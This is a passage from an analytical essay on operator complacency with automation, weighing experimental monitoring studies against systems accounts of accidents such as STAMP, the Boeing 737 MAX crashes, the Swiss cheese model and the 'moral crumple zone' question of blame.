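In most jobs, people other than the operator largely determine *c* and *d*. A manager who gives the operator more to do raises *c*, because each check now interrupts more work. If *c* quadruples, the best interval doubles, so the operator ought to check half as often, even without trusting the machine any more than before. An engineer who moves the pump's status to a screen the operator already watches lowers *c* and shortens the best interval.

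The harm from a missed failure raises a harder problem, because much of it often falls on a patient, passenger or pedestrian, while the operator or employer saves the time. Suppose that whoever decides how often to check the new pump counts only 1% of the harm, and so uses a *d* of 1 when the true figure is 100. The best interval is then 100 hours, and a failure goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average. The decision is rational given the harm that person counted, but the total loss to everyone is about five times as high as it needs to be.

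So showing that an operator checked rationally does not by itself excuse the operator. Most people would call an operator careless for ignoring harm to strangers, even if the rate of checking suited the operator's own interests. But the operator may have had little choice if the employer ignored that harm and set a workload that left time for only one check every 100 hours.

Operators also have to guess *λ*, and a long record without failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it seems. A pump that has run for 1,000 hours without a fault could still have a failure rate of 0.003 an hour, since a pump with that rate would run that long without a fault about one time in twenty. At that rate, the operator should check it about every two and a half hours. Operators who infer from 1,000 hours without a fault that a check every 10 hours is enough may be right, but they don't yet have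 enough evidence to know.

In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki conclude that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. Their argument shows that missed signals are weak evidence against an operator, but blaming the design would still require evidence that it was poor.

### Counting the checks

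Researchers can meet Moray's demand by recording how often people check and comparing that with a standard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, did so with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control plant. An automated aid diagnosed faults and advised on how to manage them. The researchers recorded how much information each participant looked up to verify the advice, and compared it with what full verification required. The participants looked up too little. When the aid gave false advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, though not everyone who checked too little made the error. (Experience of the aid's failures during training reduced the shortfall.)

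Moray could reply that full verification isn't the same as sensible verification. The calculation differs from the one for the pump because advice arrives at a known moment and the operator decides each time whether to check it. Suppose that the advice is wrong with probability *p*, that a full check takes *v* minutes and always exposes bad advice, and that acting on bad advice does harm equivalent to *D* minutes of lost work. Checking is worthwhile whenever *pD* exceeds *v*. If the aid is wrong once in 50 times and a full check takes five minutes, the operator should check every time if the harm from a wrong repair is equivalent to more than about four hours of lost work, and otherwise never. In a chemical plant the harm could easily be far greater than that, so full verification is a defensible standard. In a simulation, the harm is whatever the experimenters and participants take it to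 be. Bahner and her co-authors therefore have good evidence that people checked less than fully, and somewhat weaker evidence that they checked less than they should have.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the standard for the simulator task of 1993. They repeated that experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker, then worked out how an ideal participant would divide looks between the engine gauges, the joystick task and the fuel task. They assumed that people can watch only one task at a time and look at most once per second. They gave each task an error score between 0, for a perfect performance, and 1, for the result of never looking. For the gauges, the score was the share of automation failures missed. For the other two tasks, it was the share of time the aircraft or the fuel level spent outside its limits. They measured how quickly each score fell with more looking by having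 people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome.

The best division of looks was almost the same for good and bad automation. An ideal participant would look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, whether the automation missed two of sixteen faults or seven of them. Bagheri and Jamieson treat this rate as a reference point, since real participants also have to glance down at the keyboard. People with steady, highly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often than the optimum, while people with fluctuating automation did not differ significantly from it.

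This seems to contradict the pump example, in which a hundredfold improvement in reliability made the best interval ten times longer. The models give different answers because they measure misses differently. In the pump example, every failure does harm, so two failures do less harm than seven. Bagheri and Jamieson measure the share of failures missed, so missing both of two failures is as bad as missing all seven. Because the faults lasted only 10 seconds, anyone who wants to catch nearly all of them has to look every few seconds, however few there are.

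The share of failures missed is useful for comparing experimental groups that faced different numbers of failures. It's a poor guide to how often someone should check at work, where safety depends on the number missed. A hospital where staff miss two pump failures a year is safer than one where they miss seven. If Bagheri and Jamieson had given every missed failure the same penalty, the ideal participant with better automation would have looked at the gauges less. Their result therefore doesn't refute Moray's claim that operators should check reliable automation less often.

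A different part of the results is better evidence against Moray's defence. In the 1993 experiment, and again in Bagheri and Jamieson's, the people who caught more failures did no measurably worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, despite their extra attention to the gauges. The people with steady, reliable automation could apparently have done the same. If operators can check more without doing worse at their other tasks, those who check less are checking too little, whatever value one puts on a missed failure.

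Checking may have had a downside that nobody measured. A participant who looks every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in ten minutes. That is about 20 looks per failure if there are seven failures, and about 70 if there are two. Bagheri and Jamieson point out that their model mostly ignores the downside of "looking for nothing". They also cite a theory from the 1960s that each detection rewards people for looking, which keeps them looking. On that theory, people with reliable automation look less because they rarely find anything, whether or not they feel self-satisfied.

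Bagheri and Jamieson don't conclude that the group was complacent. Its monitoring grew worse over the first three ten-minute blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable to everyone else's. They take the improvement as evidence against complacency, which should deepen as people spend longer with a reliable machine. With only 24 people across four conditions, the trend is fragile. Even after the group began looking about as often as the others, it went on catching fewer failures. By Moray's definition, these people were not complacent in that later period, because they were no longer under-sampling. They could still have been complacent by Parasuraman's account, in which attention can leave a gauge while the eyes stay on it.

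Participants in every condition also looked at the joystick task too little and at the fuel task too much, although neither was automated. People generally divide their attention imperfectly, and this may explain some of what looks like a failing specific to automation.

A benchmark is also only as good as the analyst's knowledge of the job. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, distinguish work as someone imagines it from work as people do it. They describe a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring equipment didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, the teams went through an elaborate sequence of plugging, labelling and reassigning channels to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen. An analyst who estimated the effort of a check from the manufacturer's original screen would have calculated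 the wrong monitoring rate for that operating theatre.

### A label in place of an explanation

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that researchers should be looking for complacency at all. They used "folk model" to mean an explanation made from everyday psychological words, which sounds clear because the words are familiar. Their main example was complacency caused by automation. They argued that this explanation substitutes one label for another, that no evidence could disprove it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

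The varied definitions of complacency illustrate the charge that it is only a label. Aerossurance reports that writers have defined it in terms of boredom, over-reliance, overconfidence and contentment, among other things. A report that attributes a missed warning to complacency, and the complacency to overconfidence, still does not describe what the crew did or failed to do. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such large ideas into measurable parts.

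This was a fair criticism of the 1993 experiment. The paper quoted the NASA definition of complacency, which includes self-satisfaction, but measured how many failures people caught, not how self-satisfied they were. The criticism applies much less to Bahner and her colleagues, who defined complacency as insufficient checking and counted the checks. Dekker and Hollnagel had recommended something close to this when they urged the field to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. One can still ask why researchers need the word "complacency" for a low number of checks, since they could report the number and readers would lose only a suggestion about the operator's character.

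A related objection is that the explanation is circular. John Flach, an American psychologist, made this objection in 1995 about "situation awareness", the researchers' term for a person's grasp of what is going on. An investigator says that a pilot lost situation awareness because he was complacent, then cites the loss of situation awareness as evidence that he was complacent. Dekker repeated the objection in 2015 against Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency and bias.

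Explaining a missed failure by complacency is circular only if the miss is the sole evidence of complacency. Bahner and colleagues counted people's checks separately from their errors and found that some people checked too little without following false advice, so "complacent" did not simply mean "made the error". The 1993 experiment had no separate measure of checking, but it compared steady with fluctuating automation, so the explanation rested on something other than the misses themselves.

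### Whether evidence could count against it

Experimenters can also test claims about complacency and find them false, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no evidence could count against complacency. If the volunteers in 1993 had caught as many failures with steady automation as with fluctuating automation, the hypothesis would have failed. Bagheri and Jamieson tested the prediction that complacency grows with time, found the opposite in part of their data, and counted that against the theory.

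*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built on networks of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the influence of variable reliability and task complexity, and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator. This model also supports the view that complacency is more than a vague word, because researchers could program the idea in this detail. The model would be stronger evidence if it had predicted these results before anyone observed them.

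Defenders can protect the theory by adding conditions, for example that complacency appears only when people have other tasks. Dekker and Hollnagel's suspicion is reasonable here, because a theory with enough conditions can survive any evidence. But this condition predicts that complacency will not appear when people have no other tasks, and the 1993 researchers tested that by removing the other tasks.

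What counts as a failure of the automation is less settled. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experiments cover too few kinds of failure. Their argument drew fifteen commentaries, and in their rejoinder they identify where the field agrees and disagrees. If they are right, applying the laboratory findings to a crew whose gauge was also wrong would be an example of the overgeneralising that Dekker and Hollnagel had in mind.

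### The rebuttal and a middle position

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker, Hollnagel and another critic, David Woods. They argued that a large body of experiments supports the ideas of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Researchers can measure each through behaviour, bodily signs or by asking people, and each is distinct from performance. They also argued that a claim such as "more workload leads to less monitoring" can be true or false, but workload itself cannot, because it is a construct and not a statement of fact.

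That last argument is sound, but it applies equally to bad constructs, since nobody can falsify "bad luck" either. The rebuttal sets out to defend three ideas, and complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, is not one of them. Its case for trust supports part of the theory of complacency, because trust is supposed to reduce checking, but it leaves open whether "complacency" is a useful name for that reduced checking.

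De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, proposed using measurement theory to settle the dispute. Some measurements represent a property that exists independently of them, as a ruler represents length. Others mainly define what they measure, and people keep them because they predict something useful. For example, a doctor's quality-of-life questionnaire might help predict suicide even if quality of life isn't a single property of the patient. De Winter placed workload and situation awareness towards this second, "operational" end of the range. On this view, researchers should ask whether a measure of complacency predicts what the operator will do, rather than whether complacency really exists in the operator's head.

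By that test, measures of complacency get a mixed result. Counts of how often people check do predict who will follow false advice, but questionnaires on complacency potential do less well. De Winter found that use of the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire about mental workload, grew very quickly, but he found no sign that researchers had steadily improved it. He concluded that it was popular largely because it was already popular. Wide use of the word "complacency" is likewise poor evidence that it predicts anything.

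The dispute continued in 2024, when de Winter and Eisma, in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, pointed to the 2004 critique as a sign that the discipline relies on invalid constructs. They also cited work by Bakdash and colleagues in which measures of situation awareness did not correlate well with performance, and so failed de Winter's own test. A reply, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), accuses them of cherry-picking and says that the critique of situation awareness was "thoroughly debunked" in 2008. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle the case of complacency, which the 2008 rebuttal did not address by name.

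### The word in accident reports

The critics' charges are much stronger against investigators than against experimenters. An investigator usually has one accident and nothing to compare it with, often has no record of where the operator was looking, and seldom calculates how often the operator should have looked. The only evidence left is that the operator missed the failure, and inferring complacency from that alone is the circular reasoning that Flach described. Dekker accuses the NTSB of reasoning this way about the crew of a Comair jet that crashed after taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people.

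Investigators also cite complacency where there was no automation to monitor. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In May 2015, for example, a team at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, walked back from its place of work along a line that was open to trains, and nothing happened. After lunch the team assumed that it could safely do so again, and had a near miss. Everyone involved agreed that complacency was a factor. But calling the team complacent adds only a judgement of them, because the earlier uneventful walk already explains why they took the risk.

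"Complacency" was an ordinary word long before 1993, so these investigators were not necessarily stretching a laboratory finding. But readers may think the experiments support every use of the word. We can infer very little about men walking beside a railway from an experiment on how often students look at a gauge. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a widely used scheme for classifying human error in accidents, makes this confusion more likely because it lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it.

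Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators should ask whether a person didn't perceive the risk, or perceived it and thought it acceptable, rather than whether the person was complacent. Someone working at height, for example, may discount the danger of falling because he is wearing a harness. Her distinction is an improvement, because people who don't know about a danger need different help from people who know and carry on. But the reasoning can still be circular, because without separate evidence of what the person knew, an investigator can infer a poor perception of risk from a bad outcome just as easily as complacency.

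Dekker's main objection to de Winter's settlement in 2015 was that people outside the laboratory treat these words as names for something that went wrong in a person's mind, rather than as convenient measures. He described a criminal case in which the prosecution said that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been criminally negligent in causing two deaths. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to him, agrees that the implications are profound but argues that he tacitly relies on one view of situation awareness. It argues that whole systems lose it, rather than individual people. A prosecutor who accepted that could no longer treat the loss as the defendant's alone, and would have to explain why the displays, the procedures and the other people involved had also failed to keep track of what was happening.

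## The case that design, economics and politics produce the failure

People who take the systems position look first at the operator's job rather than the operator. They treat the technology as part of a sociotechnical system, which also includes the people, organisations, incentives and rules involved in building, using and regulating it. In their view, other people's decisions about staffing, deadlines, training and permits largely determine whether an operator notices a failure and can deal with it. They can accept that operators monitor reliable machines badly, and their oldest argument depends on it.

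### What automation leaves for people to do

That argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical and other process plants. She objected, as Parasuraman and Riley later did, that designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Operators mostly have to watch the automatic equipment and take over when it goes wrong.

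People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, the person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them.

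The 1993 volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges did well, but they had frequent faults to find, whereas Bainbridge was writing about displays on which almost nothing happens.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and may be unable to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are making the plant swing. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which nobody can do before an emergency. Yet emergencies require more skill than routine operation. She concluded that the most successful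 automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

### Accidents as normal

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, reached a similar conclusion about a whole class of technologies after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain his theory through two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly changes others. In a system with both, small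 failures combine in unexpected ways and spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare, and he argued against building such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

He also argued that extra safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in Michigan's Fermi reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

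Dulac and colleagues accept the diagnosis but think Perrow too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and procedures.

Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. If coupling is a design choice, then when an operator has no time to understand a failure, the system's design is the reason.

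### The "old" and "new" views of human error

Sidney Dekker applied similar thinking to investigations. His *Accidents are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* describes an "old view" in which systems are basically safe and unreliable people degrade them. In this view, human error explains an accident, and the remedy is to select, train, discipline or replace the people. In the "new view", error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system and itself needs explaining. Dekker lists complacency among the names investigators give to human error when they treat it as a sufficient explanation.

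The new view rests on the principle of local rationality, that people's actions make sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and what they can see at the time. Dekker cites research in which aircraft mechanics could not have completed about a third of jobs if they had followed the formal procedures. The shortcuts they take to get aircraft out on time can look like negligence after a crash.

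Hollnagel and Dekker extended this argument in 2024 to the standard remedies of human factors. They argue that these remedies are "ironies" in Bainbridge's sense, solutions that make a problem worse. Training people to do exactly what a job requires leaves them without the spare ability they need when something unexpected happens. Procedures can't cover every situation, and in an unusual one it may be safer to break them. Designers end up relying on what Hollnagel and Dekker call the "worker-as-imagined", who follows the rules but becomes creative when the rules don't cover the situation.

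Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that variation in how people work is an indispensable asset. This is a useful correction, but that variation includes missing things, and they themselves want to keep it "within acceptable limits". They give managers little help in recognising those limits before an accident.

### STAMP: an accident as a loss of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a more detailed method in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Most accident models describe a chain of failures, but she gives the example of an accident at a chemical reactor in England where every component did what its designers had specified. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day, the computer had just added a catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water when it received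 a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It therefore held the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst begins with a safety constraint, such as a pressure that the reactor must never exceed, and asks who or what enforces it. A controller may be a person, a computer, a manager or a regulator. It takes actions, receives feedback, and relies on a process model, its picture of the state of what it controls. Control can fail because the process model is wrong, because feedback is late or missing, or because nobody enforces the constraint.

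The table below sketches such a structure for an automated car that a hypothetical company is testing on public roads with a paid operator on board. The constraint is that the car must not hit anyone.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and permitting authority | Whether and how the company may test on public roads | Crashes, near misses and evidence of how well operators monitor |
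| Company managers | Crew size, shift length, mileage targets and deadlines | Missed failures, fatigue and engineers' concerns |
| Engineers | What the software does, displays and warns about | The software's mistakes and operators' responses |
| Operator | The car, by braking or steering when the software errs | A view of the road and a display of what the software has detected |
| Driving software | Steering, brakes and speed | Sensor readings |

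Suppose managers want more test miles for the same money, so they replace two-person crews with one operator per car. The operator has to record the software's behaviour as well as watch the road, and so looks at the road less often. The software seldom makes a serious mistake, so months pass without a crash. The managers can measure the savings every week, but unless they record how often operators look at the road, they can't see how the change has affected safety.

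A political decision can also contribute to the operator's failure. Suppose a state government wants the company's jobs and investment, and grants a permit on the sole condition that a licensed driver sits in each car. In the authority's process model, a human is supervising the software. Because the authority has not asked for evidence of how well the human does this, it has no reason to object when the company halves its crews. This leaves the law relying mainly on an operator who is a weak safeguard in practice.

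### How small decisions accumulate

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker calls the gradual loss of safety margins "drift into failure". His example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in its tail wore out. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991, 1,600 in 1994 and about 2,550 in 1996. Each extension after 1985 increased the interval by no more than about 60%, and each seemed reasonable to the people who made it because the previous one had caused no visible trouble.

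The assembly recovered from the sea floor showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease, so someone may have skipped the job or done it badly. But extensions to the greasing interval had made such an ordinary lapse much more dangerous. One missed greasing leaves the assembly without fresh grease for about 600 hours if the interval is 300 hours, and for about 5,100 if it is 2,550.

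### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how economic and political decisions can affect what happens in a cockpit. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. After an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

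Under competitive pressure, Boeing decided to update the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new version, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that made it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. To make the MAX easier to sell, Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to it from older 737s without simulator training. A prominent new system would have threatened that aim. According to the committee, Boeing played down MCAS, rejected an indicator light for it and removed references to it from material for pilots.

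Politics contributed to the failure through delegated certification, in which the FAA allows manufacturers' employees to do some certification work on its behalf. This saves the agency staff and money but leaves it dependent on what the manufacturer reports. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how Boeing argued that MCAS had already worked in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways. The transport department's inspector general found that Boeing did not tell the FAA the scope and potential safety effects of its changes to the software, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020) quotes the inspector general on concerns about "undue pressure" on Boeing employees doing the FAA's work at several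 sites, over which the FAA took formal action in November 2018.

The MCAS software could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and in both crashes it repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly, although one of its test pilots had found that a delay of about ten seconds could be catastrophic. In STAMP's terms, the Lion Air pilots' process model did not include MCAS, and the FAA's process model described a less powerful version of it.

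Hollnagel and Dekker write that pilots and airlines never knew about MCAS. That describes the first crash better than the second, because Boeing sent airlines a message about the system after the first crash and before the second. The second crash suggests that telling pilots was not enough, and that MCAS's dependence on one sensor mattered more than its omission from the manual.

The committee's report came from one party's staff, but others also criticized Boeing and the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times while the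 agency was recertifying the aircraft.

Republicans on the House committee drew a milder conclusion from the same process. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they stress that the FAA followed its rules and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation. The Democratic staff argue that if an aircraft complied with the rules and crashed twice in five months, the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". Two crashes are strong evidence against the FAA's certification of this aircraft but weaker evidence against its certification of others. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports the inspector general's narrower and better-supported view that the process was inadequate for assessing new systems on old models.

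The MAX is an unusually favourable case for the systems position because the pilots were plainly paying attention. It shows that commercial and regulatory decisions can cause a disaster without complacency in the cockpit. It is much weaker evidence about accidents in which the problem was in clear view but the operator had stopped looking.

### Six lessons applied to AI

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from disasters and apply them to AI. One is that organisations perceive risk poorly. They cite a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. The same failing leads people in AI companies to treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety.

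The authors also use the MAX to illustrate bad incentives, and see a parallel in companies that reward releases and give safety reviewers no veto. They compare the "AI race" to the permanent rush in the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl. Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. After its own stress test showed that it was vulnerable to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. They also warn that a system built from safe components can still be unsafe, so adding filters to an AI model doesn't establish that a hospital can use it safely.

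The remaining lesson, "kick the can", concerns operators most directly. An organisation leaves a difficult decision to the person at the end of the process, then treats a bad outcome as that person's mistake. If a medical chatbot recommends medicines that patients should not take together, for example, the nurse who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame. The authors count the fatal Uber test-car crash as an example and call the car's operator a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

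Kroll and colleagues say that human backups are generally ineffective because people who are not in active control become complacent. Their argument therefore depends on the experimenters being right. If operators could monitor reliable machines well whenever they tried, it would be much harder to fault a company for relying on human backups.

Leveson's 2026 paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, also lists overconfidence and complacency among the systemic causes of accidents. An investigator who infers complacency from a missed danger is reasoning in a circle, whether about managers or a pilot. But managers' records, such as audits they received and ignored, may provide separate evidence of complacency.

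### Where a system explanation stops

Leveson argues in a 2004 paper that the choice of a root cause is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add an earlier event. For the Cali crash, she lists seven possible explanations for why the pilot selected the wrong beacon after requesting an approach, including haste, the software's lack of feedback, poor airline training, inconsistent charts and the absence of an international standard. She writes that investigators who want someone to blame often stop looking when they find a suitable person.

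The same objection applies to explanations at higher levels. Leveson traces a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands from the operators to the government. The operators kept heating a reactor that was already too hot. They had no training in starting the plant, and everyone believed the catalyst could not react with the chemical warming it. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed and nobody had tested it again. Partly because their resources were limited, regulators mainly checked that Shell had the right documents. One could also ask who limited those resources and why voters allowed it.

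Any accident has an infinite number of causes without which it would not have happened, including the victim's decision to go to work that day. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins recommends concentrating on the causes that someone can control, which gives a practical rule for where to stop tracing them. The rule suits prevention, and it allows stopping at several causes at once. For example, Boeing could have used two sensors, and the FAA could have demanded a full account of the software.

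Politics can still influence where an investigation stops when it uses the STAMP accident model. An MIT (2009) lecture on STAMP puts Congress at the top of its example of a control structure, since legislators set the rules and budgets of regulators. A congressional committee that investigates an aircraft therefore has a reason to stop at the regulator rather than examine Congress's own role.

### The defence of the Swiss cheese model

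Hopkins wrote mainly to defend the psychologist James Reason, whose Swiss cheese model many investigators use. The model represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes come from operators' mistakes, and others from "latent conditions", such as poor maintenance, that managers or designers may have created years earlier.

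Leveson has called Reason's Swiss cheese model a reinvention of an older one in which accidents resemble a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins replies that she has misread it. A falling domino knocks over the next, but a hole in one slice does not cause a hole in another, and the next slice normally stops the hazard. Each failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. The model looks further than operator error, because Reason traced such errors to conditions in the workplace and the organisation. Hopkins also rejects Dekker's claim that the model inherits a mechanical view of cause and effect from Newton and Descartes. Reason's text supports Hopkins on these points.

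Systems theorists have two better replies. In a 2004 paper, Dekker accepts that the model can locate holes after an accident, but objects that it doesn't explain how they form. In the Alaska Airlines case, calling the 2,550-hour interval a hole leaves out the decades of reasonable-looking decisions that produced it. Leveson can point to Moerdijk, where a protection system closed a gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, and trapped the gas that burst the reactor. It is odd to call that a hole in a defence. Hopkins could answer that a badly designed defence is a latent condition, but then the two sides disagree mainly about vocabulary.

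The chance that all the holes line up also depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose a plant has four independent defences, each out of action 1% of the time. All four will be out together one hundred-millionth of the time. If cost-cutting disables all four at once for one day in a thousand, the plant is undefended about 100,000 times as often. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the worst industrial accident in history, cost-cutting had reduced staff, delayed maintenance and shut off refrigeration. Hopkins acknowledges that real defences often depend on one another, and says that this is no fault of the model. He is right, but someone who draws the defences as four separate slices can easily forget that they may depend on one another.

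The systems theorists don't form a single school either. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says that Hollnagel's account of conventional safety engineering has "very little or no resemblance" to what engineers do. She accuses him of attacking a straw man, and Hopkins accuses her of the same.

### Whether evidence could count against it

Dekker and Hollnagel complained that no evidence could disprove an explanation based on complacency, but parts of their own position have the same weakness. The principle of local rationality holds that people's actions must have made sense to them or "they would not do it", so no accident can contradict it. Dekker does offer a test, asking whether similar people in the same situation would have found the action sensible. If they would not, he says, the explanation may be sabotage or psychiatric disorder. This leaves out ordinary carelessness, which is a more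 likely explanation when a nurse skips a check that all her colleagues make.

Dekker also writes that after an accident there is no truth, "only versions". If so, the systems account is another version, and he needs a reason other than its truth to prefer it. He could say that it does more to prevent accidents, and evidence can test that claim.

A different problem with Perrow's theory is that it may be hard to test. Some researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled operations with very good safety records. Dulac and colleagues answer that these operations are not tightly coupled, and the spacing between aircraft supports their claim. But if people decide how tightly coupled a system is only after seeing its safety record, nothing could disprove the theory. To test it, they would have to measure coupling before counting accidents.

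STAMP can describe any accident as inadequate control, so no single accident could refute it. But specific claims that analysts make with it can be proved wrong. If the MAX pilots' ignorance of MCAS had been the whole problem, we would expect Boeing's message to airlines to have prevented a second crash, but it did not.

### Whether it predicts accidents

Explaining past accidents is much easier than predicting new ones. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely within the information technology sector". If most companies have them and few suffer disasters, the preconditions are little help in predicting which company will be next. Dekker adds to his own side's difficulty by arguing that organisations look messy inside whether or not they are close to an accident. To test whether such conditions predict accidents, researchers would need to compare companies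 that had disasters with similar companies that did not, and to count the maintenance intervals that airlines lengthened without harm.

One test suggests that Leveson's method can find hazards before an accident. STPA, a hazard analysis based on STAMP, looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison with HAZOP, a standard method in which experts work through possible deviations, such as a pipe with no flow. A HAZOP team had examined part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same design without knowing about the fire and found the flaw, with fewer than half as many people and less than half the time.

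This is evidence that the method can reveal dangers in advance, particularly those from automation and operators' mistaken assumptions about it. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that incident. Leveson, who developed STPA's underlying model, also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, and a method that flags enough possible dangers will eventually include the one that happens. A fairer trial would have teams apply both methods at many new plants, then compare how many later incidents each had identified in advance and how many of the dangers it flagged never occurred.

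## Whether operators should take the blame

Commercial and political decisions can help explain why an operator failed without settling who should be held responsible for the harm. People who argue about blame often treat three questions as one: what caused the accident, who could have prevented it, and who deserves punishment or must pay compensation.

Knowing what caused an accident isn't enough to determine who could have prevented it, who owes compensation, or who deserves punishment. Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist because a worn brake hose made its brakes fail. The garage that serviced the van last week could easily have prevented the crash, and the driver might have done so by testing the brakes that morning. The van's owner may have to compensate the cyclist even if he did nothing wrong, and perhaps nobody deserves to go to prison.

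Accident investigators officially deal only with causes and prevention. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, notes in its final report on Air France flight 447 that a safety recommendation "shall in no case create a presumption of blame or liability". But readers can easily interpret a list of a crew's mistakes as blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Kroll and colleagues borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Elish (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. Elish compares this to an operator taking the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. She thinks this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

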